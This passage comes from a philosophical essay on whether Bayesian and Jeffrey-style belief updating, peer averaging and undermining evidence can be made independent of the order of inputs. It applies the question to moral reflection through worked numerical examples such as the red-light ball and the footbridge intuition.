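Jeffrey wanted something simpler than Field's numbers, so in a 1988 paper he proposed describing an input by its relevance quotients, which are the ratios of new to old credences in each cell. The proposal doesn't work, even though these ratios multiply just as Bayes factors do. Wagner (2022) explains why in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s “Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability”*.

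The example about animals and future people shows the problem. When B fell from 0.68 to 0.30, her credence in B was multiplied by about 0.44 and her credence in not-B, which rose from 0.32 to 0.70, by about 2.19. If she applied those ratios at the start, where both credences are 0.50, she would get about 0.22 for B and 1.09 for not-B, which is above the maximum of 1. A relevance quotient can be applied only to starting credences low enough to keep the result at or below 1, so a credence above 1/2 cannot be doubled.

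Wagner uses Jeffrey's example, which has four worlds with credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. After he corrects some arithmetic mistakes in Jeffrey's table, the credences halfway through the reversed sequence add up to 441/437, slightly more than 1. Continuing to multiply still gives the right final credences, because multiplication commutes. But a person who stopped reflecting halfway would be left with incoherent credences.

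When Jeffrey became aware of the error, he proposed dividing by the total at each step. He never discussed this in print, but Wagner's paper reports the remedy from their conversations in the late 1990s. It makes the two orders agree, but the relevance quotients are no longer the same in both, only proportional, which is equivalent to the Bayes factors being the same. Wagner finds it ironic that Jeffrey had already published, with Michael Hendrickson, a Bayes-factor version of his rule that would have done what he wanted.

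### Why other repairs come back to Bayes factors

Wagner proved in 2002 that almost no description of the inputs substantially different from Bayes factors would also make Jeffrey conditioning commute. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's simplified statement, suppose that all four combinations of A and B start with nonzero credence, and that two people make Jeffrey updates on A and B in opposite orders. If they end with the same credences, then the Bayes factors for A and for B were each the same for both people. The exceptions are cases such as A and B being the same proposition, where only the product of the factors matters.

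This also explains the case of the thief. The odds that the thief was left-handed were even before and after the evidence about sex, so setting the probability to 0.8 corresponded to a Bayes factor of 4 in either order.

But commutativity does not determine how large the factors should be. As Pettigrew and Weisberg point out, someone who ignores every input has updates that commute, because the factor is always 1. A rule that treats all evidence for a claim as evidence against it can also commute. Making moral reflection independent of order would therefore rule out one kind of defect but leave much worse ones in place.

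Pettigrew and Weisberg therefore add further conditions for one kind of input, the opinion of an equally competent and well-informed person. Swapping the two people's credences should make no difference, and two people who are both at 0.5 should stay there. The combined credence should also change continuously, and it should rise with one person's credence when the other is at 0.5. Given these conditions, multiplying the two people's odds is the only rule for combining two credences that makes Jeffrey conditioning commute in general.

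The woman who averaged her credence of 0.8 with those of people at 0.4 and 0.2 ended at 0.4 in one order and 0.45 in the other. If she instead multiplies her odds by theirs, her odds go from 4 to 8/3 to 2/3 in the first order and from 4 to 1 to 2/3 in the second, so her credence ends at 0.4 in both.

This rule can also make people more confident than either was alone. Two people who are both at 0.8 move to about 0.94, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.8. The increase is sensible if they formed their opinions from separate evidence, but not if they both got them from the same book. Pettigrew and Weisberg claim only that multiplying is the rule to use when their conditions are reasonable and the order shouldn't matter.

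### The three arguments

The method can now handle the three-argument example without requiring credences about which arguments will turn up. The reflector starts with 1/4 in each of the four worlds. The argument for p (that strangers' claims equal those of our family) has a factor of 4, and so does the argument for q (that we owe our family more). She then becomes certain of r, that p and q cannot both be true. Multiplying gives the worlds these relative weights:

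| | Both | Only p | Only q | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor of 4 for p | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor of 4 for q | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Certainty of r | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The final weights sum to 9, so her credences are 4/9 for only p, 4/9 for only q and 1/9 for neither. Any of the six orders would give the same result. She began by asking which of the two views to give up. The arguments were equally strong, so on these numbers she should not give up one view in favor of the other, but she should now be less than 50% confident in each.

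Suppose she instead treats each argument as an instruction to set its conclusion to 0.8. If she learns r last, the result is the same as before, because p and q were independent until then. But if she learns r first, then hears the arguments for p and q in that order, she ends with 0.80 in q and only about 0.18 in p. Swapping the two arguments swaps these numbers. When the argument for q comes last, it has to raise q from 0.1 to 0.8, which takes a factor of 36, compared with only 4 when she hears it at the start.

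She doesn't have to be certain of r either. Whether p and q conflict is a philosophical question, and the argument that they do may be only fairly convincing. If that argument has a Bayes factor of 10 for r, she ends with credences of about 0.15 for both, 0.38 for only p, 0.38 for only q and 0.09 for neither, whatever order she meets the arguments in.

All this assumes that an argument has the same factor whenever she hears it. Suppose instead that she scrutinizes the second argument more closely, whichever it is, and that this reduces its factor from 4 to 2. If she hears the argument for p first and later becomes certain of r, she ends with 4/7 for only p, 2/7 for only q and 1/7 for neither. If she hears the argument for q first, she ends with 2/7 for only p and 4/7 for only q. She multiplies correctly in both cases, but the order still determines which view she favors.

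## When two pieces of learning count as the same

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that we owe our family more (q). She imagines the father at the fire, and her intuition about the case raises her credence to 0.8. Suppose instead that an argument against q had first lowered her credence to 0.2. How far would the same intuition have moved her then? To test for commutativity, we compare the same inputs in two orders, so we need a rule for when two inputs are the same.

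If two inputs count as the same when they produce the same credence, the intuition raises her credence to 0.8 again. If they count as the same when they have the same Bayes factor (the ratio of new odds to old), it raises her credence only to 0.5, since a factor of 4 turns odds of 1/4 into even odds. If they count as the same when the experience is the same, the case only has to strike her in the same way. Her new credence then depends on what that experience supports, given the argument she has already heard, and may be neither 0.8 nor 0.5.

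We can't judge whether two pieces of learning are the same by the resulting credences because, as Carnap objected to Jeffrey, these depend on everything she believed before as well as on the new input. It is harder to decide whether to compare Bayes factors or experiences.

### Five glimpses

Field took the factor to measure a stimulus's direct effect on the senses, so the same stimulus would always have the same factor. In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Garber objected that repeating the stimulus would then drive a credence toward 1. Five identical glimpses of a cloth in dim light, each with a factor of 4 for green, would turn even odds into odds of 4⁵ = 1024 to 1. Yet someone who has looked once learns almost nothing from four more looks in the same light.

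The same thing would happen with moral arguments. Suppose someone hears the argument for p (that strangers' claims on us count as much as our family's) in a lecture, then on a podcast, in a newspaper column, and from two friends who were at the lecture. If each hearing multiplies her odds on p by 4, and the first takes her confidence to 80%, the fifth takes it above 99.9%, even though she has heard only one argument. Someone could therefore change her values just by changing how often she heard it.

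Wagner replies that we learn nothing new from repeated glances, so every factor after the first is 1. This answers Garber, but it means that we can't determine the factor from the glance or the argument alone, without also knowing what came before.

A reflector's current credences may not contain enough information to tell whether two pieces of learning are the same. In an example from *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a glimpse raises someone's credence that a cloth is green from 0.2 to 0.4, and an identical glimpse a moment later should leave it roughly there. But someone else might have a credence of 0.4 for other reasons, and the same glimpse should change hers. Remembering the first glimpse would help, but Jeffrey's rule was meant for people who cannot describe exactly how the cloth looked. The second glimpse can also differ from the first without showing anything new about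 the color, for instance if a cat has come out from under the table in the meantime.

Even for a first glimpse, the Bayes factor depends on what the observer already believes. *Bayes factors*, a companion essay, describes a cloth that looks blue or perhaps green in a dim room. With no other information, an observer might raise her credence that it is blue from 0.2 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by a factor of 6 (not 8, as printed there). If she has already seen it look green in daylight, the factor is about 1. If she thinks the lamp makes green things look blue and blue things look green, her credence might fall from 0.2 to 0.1, a factor of about 0.44.

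A factor that depends on history does not always make the final result depend on order. Write β(a) for the factor that argument a has for p when she hears it first, and β(b | a) for the factor that b has once she has heard a. Her credence in p will be the same in both orders exactly when

β(a) × β(b | a) = β(b) × β(a | b).

Strict conditioning guarantees that the product of the two factors is the same in either order, because both products equal P(A and B | p) / P(A and B | not-p), where A and B are the propositions that she has heard the first and the second argument. Suppose two arguments for p share a premise. One has a factor of 4 alone, the other has a factor of 3 alone, and together they have a factor of 6 instead of 12. In one order the factors are 4 and 1.5, and in the other they are 3 and 2. If she hears the same argument twice, the first hearing has a factor of 4 and the second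 a factor of 1, whether she heard it first in the lecture or the podcast. This is one of the exceptions to Wagner's theorem, since both inputs concern the same proposition.

By contrast, when the reflector scrutinized her second argument more closely, the total support for each claim did depend on which argument came first.

The factor for a repeated argument can also be somewhat above 1 if she learns something besides the argument when she meets it again. On a second reading she may search for a flaw and fail to find one. If she hears the argument again from a philosopher who has worked through it independently, his endorsement is some evidence that it is sound.

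To tell repeats from new inputs, a person revising her beliefs needs a record of what she has already met. One option is a multiset, which counts repeats but ignores order. It works well for an example in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, where two bird counts are taken a year apart and the second is new data even if the totals match. But if she hears one argument five times, she must first decide whether to record it five times or once.

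### Reversing credences without reversing experiences

In the earlier example about animals and future people, the input that set the credence that future people have moral claims on us to 0.3 multiplied the odds by a factor of about 0.20 when it came second, and about 0.43 when it came first. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that cases like this don't show a defect in Jeffrey's rule. An experience that lowers someone's credence from 0.68 to 0.30 presumably differs from one that lowers it from 0.50 to 0.30. Reversing the order of the credences therefore doesn't reverse the order of the experiences, so the example doesn't show anyone drawing different conclusions from the same experiences.

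Lange gives a similar answer to an example from Roger Rosenkrantz. A child has knocked over a jar of paint and wonders whether his parent will spank him. A scowl followed by a laugh reassures him, but a laugh followed by a scowl does not. Lange says the child gets different evidence in the two cases, because a scowl turning into a laugh is a different event from the reverse. This is plausible for a parent whose mood is changing. It is much less plausible that hearing the argument for p and then the argument for q is always a different experience from hearing them in reverse. If it were, no order effect in moral reflection would count as a failure of commutativity. Lange's defense needs some reason, other than the difference in conclusions, to think the experiences differ.

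Cassell (2019) objects in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* that Lange's defense leaves Jeffrey's framework defective either way. If the framework's inputs are the new credences, they do not commute. If Lange is right that this doesn't matter, the framework's inputs differ from those of strict conditioning in a way that is itself a defect, and the inputs that commute are of the wrong kind.

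Strict conditioning takes a proposition as its input, such as "The parent scowled and then laughed". Someone can write that down before anyone updates on it, and two people with different opinions can both learn it. Jeffrey's rule instead takes a new credence or a Bayes factor, which already includes the learner's response. Because the rule starts only after she has responded, it can't show whether she would have responded suitably in another order.

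Lange answers the original charge, because different results from different experiences are not evidence of a fault. But he does not show that the same experiences in reverse order would lead to the same credences. Someone whose reaction to each argument depended on her last conversation could follow Jeffrey's formula exactly and still end up with credences that depended on the order. Cassell's objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants Jeffrey conditioning to be a complete theory of learning. It matters less to someone who, like Diaconis and Zabell, uses the rule to work out the consequences of credences she has already settled on. An order-independence requirement on moral reflection must also cover the earlier step from arguments and intuitions to factors, because a person reflecting is not given the factors in advance.

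### Disagreement with peers

Disagreement is a good second test because the input is easy to identify. If a colleague reports a credence of 0.2, her report is the same whether one hears it on Monday or Friday. The averager who started at 0.8 ended at 0.40 after meeting people at 0.4 and then 0.2, but at 0.45 after meeting them in the other order. Gardiner explains that averaging dilutes earlier opinions more often. In each order, the last person's opinion makes up half of the result, and the first person's opinion and the averager's original opinion make up a quarter each.

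Bayes factors are useful for building a commutative rule, but they can't be used to test whether a given rule treats order properly. A defender of averaging could say that the person at 0.2 supplied different inputs in the two orders, since her Bayes factor was 0.25 when she came first and about 0.44 when she came second. By the Bayes-factor rule, commutativity would then not have failed. But the same defence works for every order effect on a credence, because equal factors always lead to equal results, so whenever the results differ, some factor must have differed too. A proper test has to identify the inputs without looking at what the rule does with them.

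Gardiner considers several other replies. One is that a large disagreement is evidence that the other person is unreliable, and the sizes of the disagreements depend on the order. But the order also matters when disagreements are small. Someone at 0.5 who averages her view with that of a person at 0.4 and then a person at 0.6 ends at 0.525, while the reverse order leaves her at 0.475. Another reply is that after the first conversation she knows more than the second person, so they are no longer peers. She should then presumably give her own view extra weight, but averaging with fixed unequal weights also depends on order.

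The most promising reply is to average everyone's credences at once. Hers would then be (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.47, in either order. She can get the same result one conversation at a time by weighting her current view by the number of opinions already in it, so that it counts double when she meets the second person. Gardiner points out that her colleagues may have averaged with other people, and those people may have talked to each other, so she would need to find out who had consulted whom to avoid counting anyone twice. Her own assessment of the arguments might count for only a tiny fraction of the total. Gardiner thinks this makes the view much less intuitive than it first seemed, but still recommends that its defenders explore it.

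Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, finds a related problem when people average their credences and also condition on other evidence. Two people know that a coin is either fair or always lands heads. Their credences that it always lands heads are 0.8 and 0.2. If they average first, both move to 0.5, and seeing the coin land heads takes them to about 0.67. If they see the toss first, they move to about 0.89 and 0.33, which average to about 0.61. The gap grows with the disagreement. If they start at 0.99 and 0.01, they end at about 0.51 when the toss comes first, but still at 0.67 when they average first.

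Wilson adds that a disagreement and evidence to condition on sometimes arrive together. In Wilson's example, two people have credences of 0.1 and 0.9 that they disagree about more than one thing. When they share these credences, they discover a disagreement, which is also evidence on that question. The averaging view doesn't settle whether they should average or condition first, and Wilson regards a rule that always puts one first as ad hoc unless there is an independent reason for it.

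Multiplying odds, the alternative from Pettigrew and Weisberg, removes the order effect in Gardiner's cases but not in Wilson's. If the two people multiply their odds before the toss, they get even odds, and heads then takes them to 2 to 1. If they both see heads first, their odds become 8 to 1 and 1 to 2, and multiplying gives 4 to 1. This counts the toss twice, as Garber's observer counted one look five times. Taking the square root of the product would correct this, but applying that rule to one person after another would again give more influence to whoever came last. To avoid both problems, they have to know which evidence their opinions share.

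None of this shows that people should ignore those who disagree with them. Wilson objects to the philosopher Adam Elga's "equal weight view", read as an instruction to average opinions. He agrees with Elga that we should defer to others to some extent, but thinks we need a different model of deference unless we can accept both the order effects and the indeterminacy. Gardiner likewise concludes that views on which we should move toward our peers' opinions are tenable only if they can satisfy commutativity.

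### Text, premises or effect

A moral argument is harder to identify than a reported number. One option is to identify it by its text. This is easy to check, but a translation would count as a new argument. The podcast and the newspaper column would also count as new if they used different words, and a reflector who gave each new text its full factor would be back at 1024 to 1.

Arguments can also be identified by their effect. In *Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating*, Chauvin (2021) defines an argument as a function that takes each possible state of belief to a new one. He proves that, given some technical assumptions, a way of learning matches Bayesian updating under some relabeling of its beliefs if arguments commute, the same argument never takes different starting beliefs to the same result, and repeating an argument never brings beliefs back to where they were. Every repetition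 must therefore change the reflector's beliefs again. Chauvin contrasts this with deductive learning, which only rules out possibilities. Deductive learning also commutes, but ruling out the same possibility twice has no further effect.

This definition suits his purpose of comparing the structure of different learning rules. It also allows one argument to persuade someone on Monday and leave her unmoved on Friday, as long as her beliefs have changed in between. But it counts two unrelated arguments for p as the same if they change every state of belief in the same way. And suppose a lecture would persuade her if she were fresh, but leaves her unmoved when she is tired from an earlier lecture, even though her beliefs are the same in both cases. The definition counts the lecture as a different argument in each case, so the test misses the order effect it was meant to detect.

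Comparing premises works better. Two presentations contain the same argument if they derive the same conclusion from the same premises by the same steps. Paraphrases then count once, and arguments that share some premises overlap, as in the example where factors of 4 and 3 combined to give 6. Some cases will be unclear, because people can disagree about whether "distance is morally irrelevant" and "suffering matters equally wherever it happens" are the same premise. The reflector should also record separately who endorsed an argument and whether she has checked it, since these facts can be evidence too.

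If two arguments count as the same when they have the same premises and steps, the same argument can have different Bayes factors for different people, or for one person at different times. Order independence allows this, because it requires only that each person's conclusions not depend on the order in which she meets a given collection of arguments, endorsements and checks. Jeffrey suggested that people who accept someone else's response to an experience can multiply their own odds by her Bayes factor. *Bayes factors* objects that people with different background beliefs can seldom accept a response in the sense this requires. If a friend says that a lecture had a factor of 4 for her, a listener who heard the argument years ago should ask what the argument was rather than multiply her own odds by 4.

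## Evidence that undermines earlier evidence

Some inputs bear on a question only by changing how much another input should count. In an example from *Problems for Credulism* (Pryor 2013), Ursula reports that Ernie is just guessing what species Precious is. Ursula may have no view about the species herself. Her report gives a listener who had relied on Ernie a reason to stop relying on him, but no reason to think he guessed wrong. This is undermining evidence, which suggests that an earlier reason was unreliable but is not direct evidence against the conclusion it supported.

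Undermining evidence should work whether it comes before or after the evidence it undermines. Someone who hears Ernie first should lose the confidence she got from him when she then hears Ursula, and someone who hears Ursula first should never gain it. Weisberg (2009) argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that neither strict conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning can produce both results.

### Weisberg's dilemma

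A woman enters a room and sees a ball that looks red. Let E be the proposition that the ball is red, and D the proposition that the light in the room is red. The look raises her credence in E from 0.5 to 0.9. Her credence in D is 0.1, but later she discovers that the light is indeed red. Applied to this case, Weisberg's argument has four premises:

1. **Commutativity.** Her final credence in E should not depend on whether she notices the ball or the light first.
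2. **Confirmational holism.** What an input supports always depends on background beliefs. The look should therefore count for little if she knows that the light is red, and she should withdraw her extra confidence in E if she finds out later.
3. **Independence.** Before she sees the ball, the color of the light is no evidence about the color of the ball, so P(E | D) = P(E).
4. **Direct effect on E.** The look changes her credence in E, and she works out the rest by Jeffrey conditioning on E and not-E. Her credences conditional on E and on not-E therefore stay fixed (rigidity).

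Weisberg needs commutativity only in cases where the order is not itself evidence. For example, a person at her desk should be equally confident that it is raining whether she sees the rain first or hears it first. The order is not evidence in the example of the ball and the light either.

The four premises are inconsistent:

1. Independence works in both directions, so before the look P(D | E) = P(D | not-E) = 0.1.
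2. By rigidity, both conditional credences are still 0.1 after the look.
3. D is therefore still independent of E, which means that P′(E | D) = P′(E) = 0.9.

When she discovers the red light, her credence that the ball is red stays at 0.9. If she had discovered the light first, her credence would have been 0.5 when she looked at the ball, and it should have stayed near 0.5 afterward.

She could give the look a fixed Bayes factor of 9. She would then end at 0.9 in either order, so she would trust the look even if she already knew the light was red. Alternatively, she could use a factor of 9 when she thinks the light is white and 1 when she knows it is red. She would then end at 0.5 if she noticed the light first and at 0.9 if she noticed the ball first. Weisberg uses Wagner's 2002 theorem to show that no choice of numbers for E allows undermining without making the order matter.

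Strict conditioning has the same problem. If the look made her certain that the ball is red, nothing she learned later could lower her credence. The problem remains if she becomes certain only that the ball *looks* red, because Weisberg's version of holism is strong enough to cover that belief too. A neurology lab might call to tell her that she is a poor judge of how colors look to her.

Weisberg blames rigidity more than commutativity. Even a person who didn't care about order would want to lower her credence on discovering the light, and rigidity prevents this. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, points out that rigidity also prevents credence from rising when it should. Someone who learns that her color vision is unusually reliable should become more confident that the ball is red, but if the reliability of her vision was independent of E before she looked,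 rigidity keeps it independent afterwards.

### Debunking a moral intuition

Debunking arguments in ethics are meant to undermine a moral belief by explaining why people hold it. Suppose a woman imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him seems wrong to her, and her credence that it is wrong rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Later she meets an argument that her intuition responds to physical contact alone, and that dropping the man through a trapdoor by pulling a lever would not have seemed wrong to her.

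This is not evidence that pushing the man is permissible. An argument that five deaths are worse than one would be such evidence, because it bears directly on the question. The debunking argument also needs the moral premise that physical contact makes no difference in itself to whether a killing is wrong. Someone who doubts that premise should keep some of her confidence. Suppose this woman accepts the premise and should return to 0.5.

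Now suppose her updating rule gives every input a fixed Bayes factor for the claim that pushing is wrong. The intuition has a factor of 9. The debunking argument should have a factor of 1, because someone with no intuition about the case would learn nothing about whether pushing is wrong from hearing what causes other people's intuitions. But 9 × 1 is 9, so she ends at 0.9 in either order.

A factor of 1/9 would cancel the intuition, but it would also take a person without the intuition from 0.5 to 0.1, making her confident that pushing is permissible when the argument gives her no reason to think so. Two independent debunking arguments, each with a factor of 1/9, would take the original woman from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, although together they should only cancel her intuition. No single number works, because the effect of a debunking argument should depend on whether there is an intuition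 for it to debunk.

Achieving order independence this way would therefore seriously limit a reflector. She could weigh arguments for and against a moral claim, but she could never learn that one of her reasons was worthless.

### Was the update on the wrong partition?

Wagner (2011) replies in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that Weisberg applied Jeffrey conditioning to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. He argues that on an appropriate partition, later evidence can undermine earlier evidence as Weisberg demands.

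To see how rigidity can fail, let L be the proposition that the ball looks red. Suppose L has a probability of 0.9 under red light whatever the ball's color, while under white light it has a probability of 0.9 if the ball is red and 0.1 if it is another color. The woman now updates by strict conditioning on L and D.

| She has learned | Red ball, white light | Other ball, white light | Red ball, red light | Other ball, red light | Credence in E |
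|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| L | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| L, then D | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D, then L | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Later evidence can undermine earlier evidence as it should, and the order in which she gets them makes no difference. Looking raises her credence in E to 0.83 instead of 0.9 because she allows for the possibility of red light. If she then learns that the light is white, her credence rises to 0.9, so learning that her evidence is reliable also has the right effect. If she only comes to suspect the light and raises her credence in D to 0.5, her credence in E falls to 0.7.

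The table also shows where the fourth premise goes wrong. Before she looked, her credence in red light, supposing the ball was not red, was 0.1. Afterwards it was 0.5, since the two "other ball" worlds have equal shares. This makes sense, because if a ball that looks red isn't red, the light is a likely explanation. Jeffrey conditioning on E and not-E would have kept this credence at 0.1.

If the look comes first, it has a Bayes factor of 5 for E, and learning D afterwards has a factor of 1/5. If D comes first, both factors are 1. The product is 1 in both cases. As with two arguments that share a premise, the order changes the individual factors but not their product.

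Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, considers what sort of person would fit Weisberg's fourth premise. In his example, an experience makes Sophia more confident that a sock is red. If this is the experience's only effect, she has no idea whether her confidence came from vision, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. She therefore has no reason to change her mind when she learns that the light makes all socks look red. If she does know that she looked at the sock, her experience affected more than her credence about its color, and the partition should include more than the color. Huber concludes that Weisberg's paradox may limit where Jeffrey conditioning applies, but does not show that the rule is invalid.

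A person can easily end up in Sophia's position with a moral view. Years after imagining the man on the footbridge, they may remember that pushing people in front of trolleys is wrong but forget why they think so. If they then hear that physical contact influences people's intuitions about footbridge cases, they can't tell whether this should affect their view. To respond properly, they have to remember which of their views rest on which intuitions, which a list of their current credences doesn't include.

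### Weights for combinations

The calculation with L requires prior credences about how likely the ball was to look red. Miller defends a version of the reply that does without them. Jeffrey himself held that when an experience directly affects several propositions, the partition should contain every combination of them. Miller includes possible underminers among these propositions. The woman then responds to the look by setting new credences for all four combinations of ball and light, for example:

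- 0.81 for a red ball in white light
- 0.09 for another ball in white light
- 0.05 for a red ball in red light
- 0.05 for another ball in red light

Her credence in E is now 0.86 and her credence in D is still 0.1. When she learns D, only the last two combinations remain, and her credence in E returns to 0.5.

Nothing in Jeffrey's rule guarantees that she would respond suitably if she learned about the light first. But the Bayes-factor repair can be extended to cover this case. In the example, the look multiplied her credences in the four combinations by 1.8, 0.2, 1 and 1. If she applies the same multipliers when she already knows that the light is red, she multiplies the two remaining credences by 1, and her credence in E stays at 0.5. So fixed weights are compatible with undermining, provided that each weight belongs to a combination of the claim and its possible underminer. For example,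 an intuition about the footbridge could count nine to one in favor of wrongness if it responds to something morally relevant, and one to one if it responds to contact alone.

Weisberg anticipated this kind of reply in a later paper and, as Miller reports, raised two objections. First, the partition would need to include a great many possible underminers. Second, an updating rule is supposed to determine how an experience combines with background beliefs, but here the reasoner works that out before applying the rule. Miller answers that Jeffrey conditioning never determined this, since it starts from new credences and not from experiences.

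This defends Jeffrey's rule against the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves most of the work of handling undermining to the reflector. Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, concedes that much of what is interesting about undermining then happens outside the formal model. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) likewise rejects Weisberg's assumption about rigidity as too broad, but concludes that the problems of commutativity and of choosing inputs become more pressing once background information is properly taken into account. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also relies on finding the proper partition.

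### Gallow's rule

*How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* (Gallow 2014) proposes a different kind of input for cases where the evidence a person has depends on which background theory is true. In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. If the light is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, but if it is a trick light that can make the cube look any color, she has no evidence about its color.

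Let t₁ to tₙ be theories of which exactly one is true, and let eᵢ be the evidence she has if tᵢ is true. Gallow's basic rule is

P′(H) = P(H | t₁ and e₁) × P(t₁) + … + P(H | tₙ and eₙ) × P(tₙ).

Sabeen starts with a credence of 0.5 that the cube is red and 0.9 that the light is normal. After she looks, her credence that the cube is red rises to 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. When she learns that the light is a trick, it falls back to 0.5.

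Gallow shows why it is a mistake to describe Sabeen's evidence more simply as "if the light is normal, the cube is red". Suppose the cube is equally likely to be red or green and the trick light favors neither color. Conditioning on the simpler description would raise her credence in the trick light from 0.1 to about 0.18. If the cube had looked green, the corresponding description would have raised it by the same amount. So she would know before looking that she would become more suspicious of the light, whatever she saw. A bookmaker could sell her a $110 bet on normal light for $99 and buy it back for $90 after she looked. Conditioning on L avoids this problem. In the example with the ball, her credence in red light rises from 0.1 to 0.17 if the ball looks red, but falls to 0.02 if it looks any other color.

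The rule suits moral intuitions fairly well. The woman can say that her intuition is evidence that pushing is wrong if it responds to something that matters, and no evidence if it responds only to physical contact. She doesn't need to estimate how likely she was to have the intuition.

Gallow acknowledges two drawbacks. Under the basic rule, credences in the background theories never change, so the cube's looking red could not make anyone suspect a red light. Gallow's extended rule corrects this by favoring theories that better predict the evidence they agree on, such as the fact that the cube looks red. But this again requires the reasoner to have credences about how likely that appearance was under each theory.

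The other drawback is that when the rule is applied to one input after another, the result can depend on their order. Gallow proposes that the reasoner keep her original credences and a complete record of her evidence, and apply the rule to the whole record each time. This removes the effect of order, but a person who remembers only her latest credences can't do it.

Huber and Miller both show that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey conditioning, on a partition built from the theories and the evidence that goes with them. The rule is best understood as advice about which partition to use and how to weight it, and this advice is useful only to someone who can already list the theories.

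### Ranking theory and Dempster-Shafer theory

In his later paper, Weisberg argued that undermining is also a problem for two alternatives to probability. Huber thinks the same reply works for both, though he doesn't spell it out. Small versions of the red-light example support him.

Ranking theory gives each world a whole number that measures how firmly a person disbelieves it, with 0 for worlds she does not disbelieve. She believes a proposition if every world where it is false has a rank above 0. Suppose that the two white-light worlds start at 0 and the two red-light worlds at 1. If the look adds 1 to both worlds where the ball is not red, she believes that the ball is red. But she still believes it after learning that the light is red, because the red-light world with a red ball has rank 1 and the other red-light world has rank 2. If the look instead adds 1 only to the white-light world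 where the ball is not red, she again believes that the ball is red, but learning that the light is red leaves her with two worlds of equal rank, so she suspends judgment. The result is the same if she learns about the light first.

Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total weight of 1 among propositions and lets some of it stay uncommitted, so the support for a proposition and for its negation can add up to less than 1. If the look puts a weight of 0.8 on "the ball is red", that support survives the discovery of the red light. If the look instead puts the 0.8 on "the ball is red or the light is red", and she has independent support of 0.9 for white light, the two together support "the ball is red" to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When she becomes certain of red light, the theory's combination rule discards the combinations that contradict it and rescales the rest. The support for a red ball then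 falls to 0, which leaves no support for any color. Since the combination rule commutes, the order of the evidence doesn't matter here either.

Replacing probabilities with ranks or weights therefore neither causes the problem nor solves it. In all three theories, undermining fails if the input from looking at the ball concerns only its color, and works if the input takes the light into account.

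### What a reflector needs to know in advance

To use any of these repairs, a person must be able to represent the underminer and have some view about how it would affect her evidence. If she conditions on L, she also needs a proposition about the appearance and credences about when the appearance would mislead her.

Gallow objects that appearance propositions only move the problem elsewhere, like "the bump in the carpet". A drug might make Sabeen a bad judge of how the cube looks to her, and the same doubt would arise about how it *appears* to look. In ethics, a woman who reports that pushing the man seems wrong to her may only be repeating what her friends would expect her to say. She can deal with any such doubt by adding it to the partition, but if Weisberg's holism is correct, there will always be more doubts to add. In practice she can stop when the remaining doubts are too small to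 matter.

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, raises a different worry about including the circumstances of learning in the evidence. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and someone learns that at least one landed heads. If she learns this from a sign, her credence that both landed heads should be 1/3. If she sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is or seeing the other, it should be 1/2. Strict conditioning can give both answers if her evidence includes how she found out. But Yablo points out that a suitable description of the evidence can almost always be devised once the right answer is known, so the method is a poor guide for someone still working out what to think.

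In the ball example, a person can check how often she makes mistakes by looking at balls in daylight. Someone reflecting on a moral question can check only part of her evidence. She can test whether her intuition depends on contact by imagining the lever and the trapdoor, and psychologists have run experiments of this sort. But she has no independent way to count how often her intuitions are right when contact plays no part, so the moral equivalents of the 0.9 and the 0.1 for white light are partly guesswork.

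Before she meets the debunking argument, she may suspect only in a general way that her intuitions sometimes respond to things that don't matter, but this can be enough. If she gives a credence of 0.1 to the proposition that her footbridge intuition is unreliable for some reason or other, she can use that proposition in place of D, and the contact argument will have the right effect on her view about the footbridge.

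To work out which of her other views should also change, she needs the specific idea that physical contact might be distorting her judgment. A general suspicion is not enough. Suppose she also has the intuitions that hitting someone is worse than having a machine hit him and that lying to a friend is wrong. The contact argument should make her doubt the first but not the second. She will doubt both if her suspicion covers all her intuitions at once, and neither if she has a separate, unconnected suspicion about each one.

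Often she will not have had that idea before hearing the argument, and none of these rules covers a possibility she has never considered. She can still ask how much weight she would have given the intuition if she had thought of contact at the start. If she decides that an intuition caused by contact is no evidence, she returns to 0.5, just as if she had heard the debunking argument first.

But she makes this decision after holding the view for some time, and perhaps after basing other views on it. She may judge that even an intuition caused by contact is three times as likely if pushing is wrong as if it is not, leaving her at 0.75. If she had heard the debunking argument first, she would have had no settled view to protect and might have given the intuition no weight, leaving her at 0.5.

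## Iterated belief revision and the priority of recent information

Strict conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning both work on credences, but many people who think about what they owe to strangers don't have credences about it. They accept a claim, reject it or suspend judgment, and when an argument persuades them they change their minds outright. AGM, the theory behind the example of Sophia and the weather forecast, describes such people. Huber compares its ranking of worlds to an onion, with the most plausible worlds at the center. When a person learns that a claim is true, her new beliefs come from the innermost layer that contains worlds where the claim is true.

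The theory has eight postulates, of which four matter here. They concern a person who revises her beliefs by an input a.

- **Success.** She believes a afterwards.
- **Consistency.** Her new beliefs are consistent, unless a is itself a contradiction.
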